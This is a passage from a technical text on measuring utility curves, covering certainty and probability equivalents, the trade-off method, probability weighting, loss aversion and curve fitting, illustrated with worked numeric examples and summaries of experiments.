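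A stronger test is whether the scores predict choices that were not used to calculate them. Suppose a person's standard gamble scores are 0.80 for severe back pain and 0.95 for mild back pain, and their time trade-off scores are 0.50 and 0.90. The person then chooses between 20 years with severe pain and 12 years with mild pain. If every year counts the same, the gamble scores give 16 QALYs for the longer life and 11.4 for the shorter one, so they predict that the person will choose the longer life. The time trade-off scores give 10 and 10.8, so they predict the shorter one. The person's actual choice supports one set of scores over the other.

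Even this test depends on other assumptions. If the person cares less about later years, the prediction may fail even though the scores are right. Direct choices also change with how a researcher presents them. A choice between lengths of life may resemble a time trade-off more than a gamble, which would give the time trade-off an advantage.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2020), in *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?*, had 119 students value health states by both the time trade-off and the standard gamble, then asked which values better reflected their views and let them change the values. The students generally preferred the time trade-off values, especially for severe states, and on average they adjusted their values downwards. This agrees with the evidence that both methods give values that are too high, and the gamble more so. The students' judgement is not an independent measure either,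 because they may have formed their opinions of the illnesses while doing the tasks.

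## Measuring a money curve with certainty and probability equivalents

The standard gamble carries over to money more easily than the other two methods do. A sure sum replaces the state of health, and the best and worst sums under discussion replace full health and death. An adviser can fix the sure sum and ask what chance of the best sum would make the gamble equally good, which gives a probability equivalent. Because a manager can name a sum to the nearest dollar, the adviser can also fix the chance and ask for the equally good sure sum, which gives a certainty equivalent. This second version doesn't work for health, since illnesses don't come in small steps and a patient can't name one exactly as good as an even chance of full health or death.

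### A curve from certainty equivalents

Suppose an adviser wants a manager's utility curve for gains between nothing and $100,000. Counting in thousands of dollars, the adviser sets u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1 and offers a gamble with an even chance of 100 or nothing. Through a series of choices, the manager settles on 35 as the sure sum that is exactly as good. The two options have equal expected utility, so

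u(35) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The next two gambles use 35 as one of their ends. The manager finds a sure 60 as good as an even chance of 100 or 35, and a sure 14 as good as an even chance of 35 or nothing. This gives

u(60) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

u(14) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25

Researchers call this procedure midpoint chaining. Each answer lies halfway in utility between the two outcomes of its gamble, and more questions would halve the gaps again. The curve through these points is concave, since the first quarter of the utility scale covers $14,000 and the last quarter covers $40,000.

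The adviser can check the answers with a new gamble, an even chance of $14,000 or $60,000. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5, so it should also be worth $35,000 to the manager. If it is, the curve is ready for use. A project with a 70% chance of earning $100,000 and a 30% chance of earning nothing has a utility of 0.7. If straight lines join the points on the curve, a sure $55,000 has the same utility, so the manager should swap the project for any sure sum above that. The project earns $70,000 on average, so the risk premium is $15,000.

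### The same curve from probability equivalents

With probability equivalents, the adviser picks the sums and varies the chance of winning 100, as in a health gamble. If the manager finds a sure 35 as good as a 0.5 chance of 100, then u(35) = 0.5. A manager who follows expected utility and gave the answers above must say 0.25 for 14 and 0.75 for 60, so both methods give the same curve. In this method the gamble always has the same two prizes, and the adviser can ask about any sum directly.

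Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, list two further versions, in which the client names the best or the worst prize of the gamble, but advisers mostly use certainty and probability equivalents.

Singpurwalla (2009), in *The Utility of Reliability and Survival*, calls both certainty equivalents and probability equivalents cumbersome because it is hard to find an exact point of indifference. He prefers to ask only for simple choices and then estimate the chance at which the person would take the gamble half the time. Probability equivalents may be the harder of the two. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, cites two experiments from the 1970s in which untrained people found them more difficult than certainty equivalents, and suggests that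 people rarely have to judge a probability in daily life.

### How errors carry forward

In midpoint chaining, each question after the first uses an earlier answer, so errors carry forward. Suppose the manager's true certainty equivalent for the first gamble is 35, but she says 40. The adviser records u(40) = 0.5 and builds the next two gambles on 40. Even if she answers those perfectly, all three points she has given will be wrong.

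| Sum she names | Utility the adviser records | Utility on her true curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 0.775 |

The error of 0.05 halves when it passes to the next answers, but those answers will have their own errors, which also pass on. The check can reveal the problem. For an even chance of 16 or 64, she would name about 37.5 instead of 40, and the adviser would know to go back to her earlier answers.

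Blavatskyy's analysis confirms that an error in a probability equivalent affects only the utility being measured. If she says 0.55 instead of 0.5 for a sure 35, then u(35) is wrong, but the utilities of 14 and 60 are unaffected. An adviser therefore has to decide whether keeping errors from spreading is worth asking harder questions.

### One person, two curves

Under expected utility, the choice of procedure should not affect the curve. Hershey and colleagues saw signs that it does in a set of published curves for wealth and investment returns. Two other researchers had split each curve at a target and noted its shape on either side. A convex curve, which gets steeper as sums rise, means that the person likes risk.

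| Procedure | Below the target | Above the target |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalents (17 curves) | 16 convex | 13 concave |
| Probability equivalents (11 curves) | 9 concave | 8 convex |

The two procedures gave nearly opposite shapes, but the curves came from different people in five studies, so something other than the procedure might explain the contrast. In the team's own experiments, published the next year in *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), certainty equivalents generally made people look more willing to take risks than probability equivalents did. The curves also changed with the wording of the question and with whether people were taking on a risk or getting rid of one.

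A stricter test puts both questions to the same person. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, did this in four experiments covering gains and losses and both orders of the questions. Suppose a manager says that a sure 35 is as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing. The manager is later offered the sure 35 and asked what chance of 100 would make the gamble equally good. The answer should again be 0.5. Probability weighting alone cannot explain a different answer, because someone who treats an even chance as 0.42 should do so both times.

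The answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments. The size of the inconsistency depended on how cautious a person's first answer was and on whether the question was about gains or losses. Hershey and Schoemaker showed that random error can bias a curve, but that this bias differs from the one they observed. None of five other explanations, including regret and anchoring on a number in the question, could account for the whole pattern alone.

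A change of reference point could explain why certainty and probability equivalents produce different money curves. When the sure sum is fixed, people may count gains and losses from it, as they seem to do in health gambles. Suppose a manager values every dollar equally, weights probabilities correctly and counts losses double. If asked for the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 100 or nothing, she sees only gains and says 50. If asked for the probability equivalent of a sure 50, she sees the gamble as a gain of 50 or a loss of 50. She needs a probability p of winning such that p × 50 = (1 − p) × 100, so she says 0.67. Her first answer gives a straight line and her second a concave curve.

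Johnson and Schkade (1989), in *Bias in Utility Assessments*, used both procedures and found that the bias was less regular. Its direction and size changed with the chance in the gamble and the distance between its prizes. Showing people a starting number could also change the direction. People who used rules of thumb were significantly more biased than people who worked with something like an average. One such rule of thumb would be to start from the average payoff, 50, and take a little off for the risk, which gives much the same answer whatever the person's curve looks like.

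More recent experiments support the idea that people take the fixed option as their reference point. Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, divided 136 students in San Diego into two groups. One group compared each fixed gamble, over sums up to $30, with a list of rising sure amounts. The other compared each fixed sure amount with a list of gambles that had a rising chance of paying $30. The first group behaved almost as if only the average payoff mattered, while those in the second were three to four times as likely to be risk-averse. In a separate experiment, 76 students answered both kinds of question, with the same result.

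Sprenger explains this with a theory by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which a reference point can itself be a gamble. A result is worth its dollars, plus or minus its difference from what the person expected, with losses counting more. Suppose the choice is between a sure $15 and an even chance of $30 or nothing, and losses count double. Someone who expects the sure $15 will want a 0.60 chance of the $30 before switching. Someone who expects the gamble will find the sure $15 disappointing compared with the $30, but keeping the gamble can also disappoint, since they may hope for $30 and get nothing. These effects cancel, so the certainty equivalent is exactly $15, however much the person dislikes losses.

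If this is right, a manager's curve depends on which option the adviser holds fixed. Certainty equivalents would then hide loss aversion without correcting for it. This matters if the company's real decisions risk something it already has.

### The chance in the gamble changes the curve

Probability weighting cannot explain the gap between the two procedures, but it can distort both. Suppose a manager has a straight utility curve but treats an even chance as 0.42, the typical weight under the formula in the last section. Her certainty equivalent for an even chance of 100 or nothing is then 42, and an adviser who assumes expected utility concludes that she dislikes risk.

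Chaining repeats the distortion. She next names 66.4 for the gamble between 42 and 100, and 17.6 for the gamble between nothing and 42. For the gamble between 42 and 66.4 she names 52.2, and the adviser gives it a utility of 0.625 when it should be 0.522. The error has grown from 0.08 at the first answer to 0.10.

The check reveals her probability weighting, however. She would name 38 for an even chance of 17.6 or 66.4, which is below her first answer of 42. Anyone who gives an even chance a weight of 0.42 will value the check gamble below their first answer, whatever the shape of their curve. An adviser who finds this with several ranges of money should suspect probability weighting rather than a slip.

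The curve also depends on which chance the adviser uses. By the same formula, this manager would name about 19 for a 10% chance of 100 and about 71 for a 90% chance. The adviser would record u(19) = 0.1 and u(71) = 0.9, so the manager would appear to like risk at the bottom of the scale and dislike it at the top. In the French experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues, certainty equivalents for a one-third chance, which people weight about correctly, agreed with the other methods, but those for a two-thirds chance did not.

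McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, argue that the measured curve depends on the chosen chance because people find certainty especially attractive. They therefore compare gambles only with other gambles. To value 35, the adviser might offer a 0.5 chance of 35 against a chance r of 100, where losing either gamble pays nothing. Under expected utility, indifference means that 0.5 × u(35) = r, so an answer of 0.25 gives u(35) = 0.5. Every question uses the same worst and best prizes, and no question contains an earlier answer. Risk-risk questions in health work the same way.

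Experiments partly support their approach. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility described people's choices well when no option was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of them. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, asked 65 economics students in Murcia about the same health states using five methods, in five sessions at least a week apart. For 24 years in one of these states, the median answers imply the following utilities if people obey expected utility and value all years equally.

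| What the student compared | What the student named | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure outcome and gamble | Years of full health in the gamble | 0.79 |
| Sure outcome and gamble | Chance of full health | 0.68 |
| Sure outcome and gamble | Years in the sure outcome | 0.60 |
| Two gambles | Chance of full health | 0.49 |
| Two gambles | Years of full health | 0.46 |

The two methods that compared gambles with gambles nearly agreed, and the three that involved certainty did not. The study offers no independent evidence that 0.47 is closer to the truth than 0.68.

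Comparing two gambles would also fail for people who weight probabilities by the usual formula. The manager with the straight curve values a 50% chance of 42 at about 17.7. Because the formula gives small chances too much weight, she values a 9% chance of 100 the same. The adviser would compute u(42) = 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18, which is further from the true 0.42 than the ordinary answer of 0.5. The method therefore works only if people weight small chances fairly accurately when both options are risky, as the students in Murcia seem to have done.

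### Correcting the answers

If an adviser knows how a person weights probabilities and losses, the answers can be corrected afterwards. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed formulas for this. They assume that people answering a certainty-equivalent question count from the worst prize, so that everything is a gain. The utility of the sum they name is then w(p) instead of p. In a probability-equivalent question people count from the sure sum, as in the health gambles of the last section, and the utility is

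u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p)]

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses given there, and 2.25 is the figure for loss aversion.

Suppose a manager values an even chance of 100 or nothing at a sure 35, but later asks for a 0.70 chance of 100 before giving up a sure 35. Without correction, the first answer gives 35 a utility of 0.50 and the second gives 0.70. Correcting the first for probability weighting gives w⁺(0.5), or 0.42. In the second, the manager treats the 0.70 chance of a gain as 0.53 and the 0.30 chance of a loss as 0.33, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. The corrected utility is 0.53 / (0.53 + 2.25 × 0.33), which is also 0.42, so one curve can explain both answers.

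The correction makes a large difference to the chained curve from the beginning of this section.

| Sum | Uncorrected utility | Corrected utility | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 35 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

About half of the apparent caution disappears. But the manager in that example passed the check, again naming 35 for an even chance of 14 or 60. If she had weighted an even chance as 0.42, she would have named about 32, so the standard correction would make her curve less accurate. Average weights are a reasonable guess for someone whose habits are unknown, but a few extra questions can test that guess.

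Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker reported that their corrections removed the discrepancy between the two procedures in their experiment. Corrections worked less well in the later study in Murcia, which compared each pair of its five methods for two health states and three lengths of life, making 60 comparisons. Under expected utility, 44 of them showed a significant difference, and 33 still did with the standard corrections.

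The number fell to 15 when the researchers chose the weights that best fitted the students' answers. This makes the correction look better than it is, because they chose the weights to bring the methods as close together as possible. Even so, prospect theory did better than any rival theory they tried. The main problem with the standard weights was that they gave too much weight to small chances, which raised the utilities from the comparisons of two gambles.

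An adviser can also build the correction into the questions. Blavatskyy recommends finding the chance that a person treats as one half and using it instead of 0.5 in the midpoint chaining. By the usual formula, that chance is about 0.65. The manager with the straight curve would value a 65% chance of 100 at about 50, and 50 would correctly get a utility of 0.5. Finding her personal chance takes an extra set of questions from the trade-off method, which does not require knowing how a person weights probabilities. *Equal Tails* (2015) instead gives the options the same range of outcomes, which made the curves from certainty equivalents less bent in an experiment.

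### When options are hard to compare

The explanations so far assume that people have definite preferences, which weighting and loss aversion distort in a regular way. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024; updated October 2026) proposes that much of the distortion comes from uncertainty about how the options compare. A sure $9 is hard to compare with a 25% chance of $27 because it is more certain but smaller. In the model, people who are unsure which option is better give answers closer to the middle of the list of possible answers.

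This predicts opposite errors in the two procedures. Suppose a manager has a straight curve, the list runs from 0 to 100, and uncertainty moves each answer a fifth of the way towards 50. Her certainty equivalents for a 10% and a 90% chance of 100 are 18 and 82, instead of 10 and 90. The adviser records u(18) = 0.1 and u(82) = 0.9, which give a curve that is convex at the bottom and concave at the top. Her probability equivalents for a sure 10 and a sure 90 are 0.18 and 0.82, which give a curve that is concave at the bottom and convex at the top.

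Shubatt and Yang found this reversal in their experiments. Certainty equivalents gave the usual pattern of probability weighting, and probability equivalents gave the opposite. The reversal also appeared in questions about waiting for money. When people saw the same problem twice, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the hardest comparisons than on the easiest.

Loss aversion and difficulty should affect answers about large sure sums differently. If people fear losing the sure sum, their probability equivalents will be too high throughout the scale, whereas if they drift towards the middle, their answers will be too high for small sums and too low for large ones. The old curves that Hershey and colleagues examined have the shapes that drift would produce under both procedures, at least if the gambles spanned the target. Sprenger's results are closer to what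 loss aversion predicts. Both effects may well be present, and their relative strength probably depends on the sums and the layout of the list. An adviser can test for drift by repeating a question with a list that has a different middle. If the answer moves with the list, it is weak evidence of the manager's preferences.

### Paying people for their answers

People might answer more carefully if their answers affected what they received. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a way to link payment to stated certainty equivalents. The participant owns a gamble and states the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated price, the participant sells the gamble at the drawn price. Otherwise, the participant plays the gamble.

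Misstating the price can only hurt participants. Suppose the gamble is worth $35 to a participant who asks for $45 in the hope of a better deal. If the experimenter draws $40, the participant keeps the gamble instead of getting $40. A participant who asks for only $25 has to sell the same gamble for $30 if the experimenter draws that price.

This reasoning is not obvious to everyone, and Sprenger describes an unresolved dispute over how far misunderstandings of the mechanism have affected experiments. The mechanism also has a theoretical weakness, because the random price turns the whole procedure into a larger gamble. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that people who violate the independence axiom may then do best to state something other than their certainty equivalent, which makes the mechanism least dependable for the people whose answers need checking.

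Real payment also seems to change answers less than one might hope. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite a review of experiments with moderate sums, which found that the effect of payment varied by task. For questions like these, payment made answers less scattered but did not change their general pattern. Less scatter is useful in a chained procedure, where errors carry over from one answer to the next. But Sprenger gave his students an incentive to answer carefully, and the two procedures still disagreed.

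An adviser to a company could hardly pay a manager by these rules anyway. Gambles over $100,000 would cost too much, and gambles over $30 would measure only her attitude to sums too small to matter to her or the firm.

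## The trade-off method

An adviser can ask questions that probability weighting does not affect, instead of correcting a manager's answers for it. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published one way to do this, the trade-off method, in 1996. The manager compares two gambles with the same chances, and the weights she gives to the chances cancel out. She doesn't need to know what the chances are.

### Four questions with a coin

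The adviser picks two reference sums, r and R, with R the larger, and a starting sum x₀. Suppose r is $5,000, R is $10,000 and x₀ is $15,000. The manager compares two gambles on a coin toss. The first pays $15,000 on heads and $10,000 on tails. The second pays $5,000 on tails, and the adviser varies its payment on heads until the manager finds the two gambles equally good. She does so at $27,000, which becomes x₁. The adviser then replaces the $15,000 in the first gamble with $27,000 and repeats the question.

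| Gamble with R | Gamble with r | Her answer | Utility | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or 10 | x₁ or 5 | 27 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 27 or 10 | x₂ or 5 | 41 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 41 or 10 | x₃ or 5 | 59 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 59 or 10 | x₄ or 5 | 81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In every question she gives up the same 5 on tails in return for more on heads, so the four improvements on heads must be worth the same to her. If the adviser sets u(15) = 0 and u(81) = 1, each step adds 0.25 to utility. The steps grow from 12 to 14, 18 and 22, so the curve through the five points is concave.

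These are roughly the answers of someone whose utility is the square root of the sum and who gives an even chance a weight of 0.42. If the adviser asked her for a certainty equivalent, she would value an even chance of 81 or 15 at about 36.5, and the adviser would record u(36.5) = 0.5. On the trade-off curve, 36.5 has a utility of 0.42, and the sum with a utility of 0.5 is 41.

### Why the weights cancel

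Let p be the chance of heads. Under prospect theory, the better prize of a gamble over gains gets the weight w(p) and the worse prize gets 1 − w(p). The first answer means that

w(p) × u(x₁) + (1 − w(p)) × u(r) = w(p) × u(x₀) + (1 − w(p)) × u(R)

and rearranging gives

w(p) × [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w(p)) × [u(R) − u(r)].

The second answer gives the same equation with u(x₂) − u(x₁) on the left. The right-hand side has not changed, so

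u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀)

whatever w(p) is. Someone who obeys expected utility has w(p) = p, and the result is the same.

The derivation holds only if the sum on heads is the better prize in both gambles throughout the sequence, or the worse prize in both throughout, because a prize's weight depends on its rank. Suppose a manager has a straight utility curve, gives an even chance of the better prize a weight of 0.42, and faces the same reference sums but starts from x₀ = 0, which is now the worse prize in its gamble. Her answers are 3.6, 8.1, 14.3 and 21.2. The steps grow from 3.6 to 6.9, so her utility curve looks concave although it is straight. The steps become equal only once the sums on heads are above 10.

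An adviser who wants a curve that starts at zero can instead put both reference sums above the whole range. Bleichrodt and Pinto did this with years of life in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, starting from 0 and using reference values of 45 and 55 years. They had to drop one student whose sequence passed 45.

### Events with unknown chances

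Any uncertain event, such as a rival launching a product this year, can replace the coin. The manager never has to say how likely the launch is, as long as her opinion of its likelihood stays the same during the interview.

Wakker also uses these comparisons to test expected utility. If questions about one event imply that going from 27 to 41 is as good as going from 15 to 27, questions about another event must not imply that going from 27 to 45 is as good as going from 15 to 27. He proves that people whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and who always prefer more money, maximise expected utility with subjective probabilities if and only if their preferences contain no such contradictions. The manager with the straight curve would fail the test. Her sequence from zero implies that going from 3.6 to 8.1 is as good as going from 0 to 3.6, but a sequence with both reference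 sums above the range would imply that going from 3.6 to 7.2 is as good.

### What the first experiments found

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method with four-step sequences. Bleichrodt and Pinto report that people in this experiment were more risk-averse in gambles over years of life than in gambles over money, although the trade-off curves for the two had a similar shape. With certainty or probability equivalents, the extra risk aversion would have affected the shape of the curve for years. If prospect theory is right, people were more risk-averse because they weighted probabilities differently in the gambles over years of life.

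Abdellaoui's *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (2000) added a second stage that measures probability weights. Once the utility curve is known, the adviser can ask the manager what chance of getting 81, with 15 otherwise, would be as good as a sure 41. Since u(41) = 0.5, the chance she names must have a weight of one half. Asking the same question about 27 and 59 shows which chances she gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

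*Eliciting Gul's theory of disappointment aversion by the tradeoff method* (Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt, 2007) describes Abdellaoui's experiment with 40 French economics students. The sequence for gains started at 1,000 francs (about €150) and ran for six steps, with reference sums of 500 francs and zero and a two-thirds chance of the larger prize. The median student valued x francs at x^0.89, which is close to a straight line. Students typically gave a weight of one half to a chance of 0.65, and the weights fitted the usual formula with g = 0.60. Tversky and Kahneman found g = 0.61 in 1992, but they also assumed a formula for the utility curve.

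Most of the caution in such answers therefore comes from the weights. Someone with this curve who weighted chances correctly would value an even chance of $100,000 or nothing at about $46,000. Giving the even chance a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.5 lowers this to about $38,000, so the weights account for roughly $8,000 of the $12,000 risk premium and the curve for the other $4,000.

Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt used the data to test a simpler theory by the economist Faruk Gul, which adds a single number for fear of disappointment to expected utility. It implies that a person gives too little weight to every chance of the better prize, or too much to every chance. Most of the students did neither, since 39 of the 40 gave too little weight to the chance that they treated as five sixths, but only 15 gave too little to the chance that they treated as one sixth.

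Bleichrodt and Pinto found the same pattern when they asked 49 Spanish students about years of life. The median student gave a 10% chance a weight of 0.22 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.68. Respondents answered in years in both stages, which avoids the distortion that a change from money to probabilities might cause.

### Losses and loss aversion

A trade-off sequence can also run downwards through losses. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) lists five studies that did this. In all five, the typical curve was slightly convex, so each further dollar lost hurt a little less than the one before, but many individuals had straight or concave curves.

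The trade-off method alone cannot measure loss aversion, because its utility curves for gains and losses each have their own arbitrary unit. A gamble that mixes a gain with a loss would connect them, but people may weight chances of gains and chances of losses differently, and these weights don't cancel. Abdellaoui and colleagues solved this problem with a four-step procedure. They first use short trade-off sequences to find the chance that a person treats as one half, once for gains and once for losses. Using the chance for losses, they then find certainty equivalents that divide the utility scale for losses into halves and quarters. Three further questions connect losses to gains, and more certainty equivalents complete the curve for gains.

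Suppose a manager answers the connecting questions as follows. She finds a sure loss of 10 as bad as an even chance of losing 22 or nothing. She would accept a coin toss that loses 22 on one side only if the other side paid at least 48. She values an even chance of winning 48 or nothing the same as a sure gain of 20. Since the even chance of winning 48 exactly offsets the even chance of losing 22, a gain of 20 is worth as much to her as a loss of 10 hurts. The adviser can work this out without knowing how she weights the probabilities.

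Abdellaoui and colleagues tried this with 48 French students and imaginary sums of up to 100,000 francs, about a year's income for them. The median student felt a loss 1.69 times as strongly as an equal gain, and 39 of the 48 were loss averse by this measure. When loss aversion was measured only with the sums closest to zero, the median was 2.54. Only 13 students were loss averse under a strict definition, which requires the utility curve to be steeper at every loss than at any gain. Anyone who corrects a manager's answers with the standard 2.25 is therefore also choosing a definition of loss aversion.

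Probability weighting also affected the curves. For gains, the median power was 0.72, but the same answers would have given 0.58 if the researchers had assumed expected utility.

The method did not pass all of the researchers' checks. They paired gains and losses of equal strength and asked the students what chance of the gain would make each pair just acceptable. According to the theory, this chance should not depend on the size of the sums. The median was 0.52 for the smallest pair and 0.64 for the largest, so the students were more cautious about large sums than the theory predicts.

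Their loss curves were also more convex than those from the five trade-off studies, with a median power of 0.73 against 0.84 to 0.97. Both methods should give the same curve if prospect theory is true. The larger sums might explain the difference, but one of the earlier studies used losses of similar size. The researchers suspect that trade-off questions are more demanding.

Later work has applied the approach to events without stated chances. In *Choice-Based Elicitation and Decomposition of Decision Weights for Gains and Losses*, Abdellaoui, Vossmann and Weber measured utility with trade-off sequences, then used certainty equivalents to find how people weighted uncertain events. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) measured the whole of prospect theory, including loss aversion, without assuming a formula for any part of it. They found that utility and loss aversion were the same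 whether or not people knew the chances.

### The price of the method

Trade-off questions are harder to answer than questions with a sure option, because the manager has to keep four sums of money in mind. Blavatskyy reports that Wakker and Deneffe's untrained respondents found them more difficult than certainty or probability equivalents.

The full procedure also takes many questions. The 48 French students each gave about 27 indifference points, not counting checks. At five to seven choices per point, that is roughly 140 choices, and the interviews lasted about an hour. A four-step sequence for gains alone would need only about 20 choices.

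The adviser cannot decide in advance where the curve will end, because the manager's answers set the length of each step. A sequence that stops at $81,000 does not measure the utility of a project worth $500,000. Widening the gap between the reference sums makes the steps longer but leaves fewer points for the smaller sums.

Errors carry forward, as they do in midpoint chaining. If the manager with the square-root curve says 30 instead of 27 and makes no further mistakes, her sequence becomes 15, 30, 46, 65 and 87. The adviser records utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for the three middle sums, but the correct values are 0.29, 0.53 and 0.77.

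Wakker and Deneffe expected the error to grow along a trade-off sequence, but Blavatskyy showed that the middle of the utility curve is the least certain part, since the ends are 0 and 1 by definition. His procedure uses a short trade-off sequence only to correct the chance in midpoint chaining. It is the best procedure for curves of 19 points or more if all types of question are equally prone to error and the chance in the trade-off questions has a weight of at most one half. Experimenters who used trade-off sequences alone limited them to four to six steps.

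Bleichrodt and Pinto simulated random errors of about 5% in their respondents' answers and found that these led to smaller errors in the probability weights. However, they looked at averages over the whole group, where individual errors partly cancel. Errors can't cancel this way when an adviser interviews only one manager.

Their simulation also assumed that answers are as likely to be too high as too low. *Asymmetric noise and systematic biases* (2020) shows that lopsided errors can bias the whole curve. Suppose a manager's curve is straight and her true steps are 10 each, but every sum she names is 5% higher than it should be given the previous one. Starting from 10, she names 21, 32.6, 44.7 and 57.4. Her steps grow from 11 to 12.7, so the adviser wrongly concludes that her curve is concave.

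Paying people for their answers creates another problem, because someone who sees how the questions are linked can gain by exaggerating. Abdellaoui told his students that one of them, chosen at random, would play some of his or her choices about gains for real money. In the coin example, if a manager overstates x₁ as 35, the next question will offer her a gamble that pays 35 or 10 instead of 27 or 10. To get there she must turn down gambles that she would rather have, such as one paying 30 or 5, but she loses money by this only if the experimenter draws that choice. Mixing questions from several sequences makes the link harder to see. Paying for answers about losses would mean taking money from participants, which Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt consider unethical.

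### Managers or students?

Nearly all the evidence comes from students in laboratories. Adam Booij and Gijs van de Kuilen asked members of the Dutch public trade-off questions, but there seems to be no published case of a company that based its policy on a utility curve measured this way.

The format might suit managers better than students. Companies often choose between two projects that depend on the same uncertain event, such as a regulator's decision, and a trade-off question has the same structure. Managers might also see more quickly how the questions are linked, and one who wants the company to take more risks could use this to make the curve look straighter. An adviser could check for this by starting a second sequence from a different sum. If a manager says that going from 27 to 41 is as good as going from 15 to 27, a sequence that starts at 20 should give a curve of the same shape.

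## Fitting a curve to inconsistent answers

A manager's answers seldom lie on a smooth curve. Suppose an adviser asks for probability equivalents for a gamble that pays either $100,000 or nothing, and the manager names 0.36 for a sure $20,000, 0.50 for $40,000, 0.80 for $60,000 and 0.86 for $80,000. The adviser can join the points with straight lines, smooth them with overlapping segments, or assume a formula and find the parameters that fit best. The table compares the results, with sums in thousands of dollars.

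| | Points joined | Overlapping segments | Exponential formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of 20 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Utility of 40 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Utility of 60 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Utility of 80 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Certainty equivalent, even chance of 20 or 60 | 45.3 | 39.3 | 37.4 |
| Certainty equivalent, even chance of 40 or 80 | 52.0 | 56.2 | 57.4 |

Joining the points treats every wobble in the curve as a real preference. The manager would then pay $5,300 more than the average payoff for the first gamble, but would sell the second for $8,000 less than its average. A person's attitude to risk is unlikely to change so much over $20,000.

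To fit overlapping segments, the adviser finds the best straight line through each set of three neighbouring points, first 0, 20 and 40, then 20, 40 and 60, and so on. The utility at each sum is the average height of the lines that cover it, except that the two ends stay at 0 and 1. The resulting curve is concave throughout, although no formula forces it to be. This method would smooth away a real bend in the curve along with the mistakes.

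The exponential formula has one unknown, the risk tolerance R. The adviser tries different values and keeps the one that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers, which here is $75,000. This gives the smoothest curve and the easiest to use, but the adviser has already decided most of its shape by choosing the formula. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, point out that a formula won't exactly fit even a perfectly consistent person's answers unless that person's curve happens to follow it.

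### What each formula implies about wealth

Advisers mostly use three formulas:

- exponential: u(x) = −exp(−x/R)
- power: u(x) = x^a, with a between 0 and 1 for someone who dislikes risk
- logarithmic: u(x) = ln(x), which is Bernoulli's curve and the limit of the power family as a approaches 0

The curves can look almost the same over a narrow range of money, but they imply different behaviour as a person or firm gets richer. The table shows the risk premium for an even chance of winning or losing a sum, where x is total wealth and R is 100.

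| Formula | Stake 10, wealth 100 | Stake 10, wealth 1,000 | Stake 100, wealth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.50 | 0.50 | 43.4 |
| Square root | 0.25 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| Logarithmic | 0.50 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

With the exponential formula, the premium for a given gamble is the same at any level of wealth. With the power and logarithmic formulas, if the stake is a constant share of wealth, so is the premium, and a firm that grows tenfold will therefore take gambles ten times as large. Most people probably take larger risks as they get richer, which counts against the exponential formula over long periods. An adviser who uses it has to measure R again when the firm has grown or shrunk a lot.

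The power formula gives this result only if x is total wealth. Researchers often apply it to gains and losses counted from zero, as in the trade-off experiments, and then it implies nothing about wealth.

### Curves with two pieces

A single concave formula cannot describe someone who avoids risk with gains but seeks it with losses. In *Two-Piece von Neumann–Morgenstern Utility Functions* (1979), Peter Fishburn and Gary Kochenberger examined 30 published curves for changes in wealth or returns on investment. They split each curve at a target, usually the point of no change, and fitted linear, power and exponential formulas to each side separately.

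The most common shape was an S, convex below the target and concave above it. The least common was concave on both sides, the shape that the standard theory of a cautious investor suggests. The curve was usually steeper below the target, and the median ratio of the slope below to the slope above was about 4.8. Power formulas usually fitted best when a side of the curve had the same shape as in an S, and exponential formulas usually fitted best when it had the opposite shape.

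The evidence for the S-shaped curve is weaker than these results suggest, because Hershey and colleagues found that the shape of these curves nearly reversed when the procedure changed. Two-piece curves also need more data. Four answers are enough to estimate one R, but with only two on each side of the target, a single mistaken answer can make a convex piece look concave.

### Exponential utility and risk tolerance

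The exponential formula is popular with advisers to companies because it turns any gamble into a certainty equivalent in one step:

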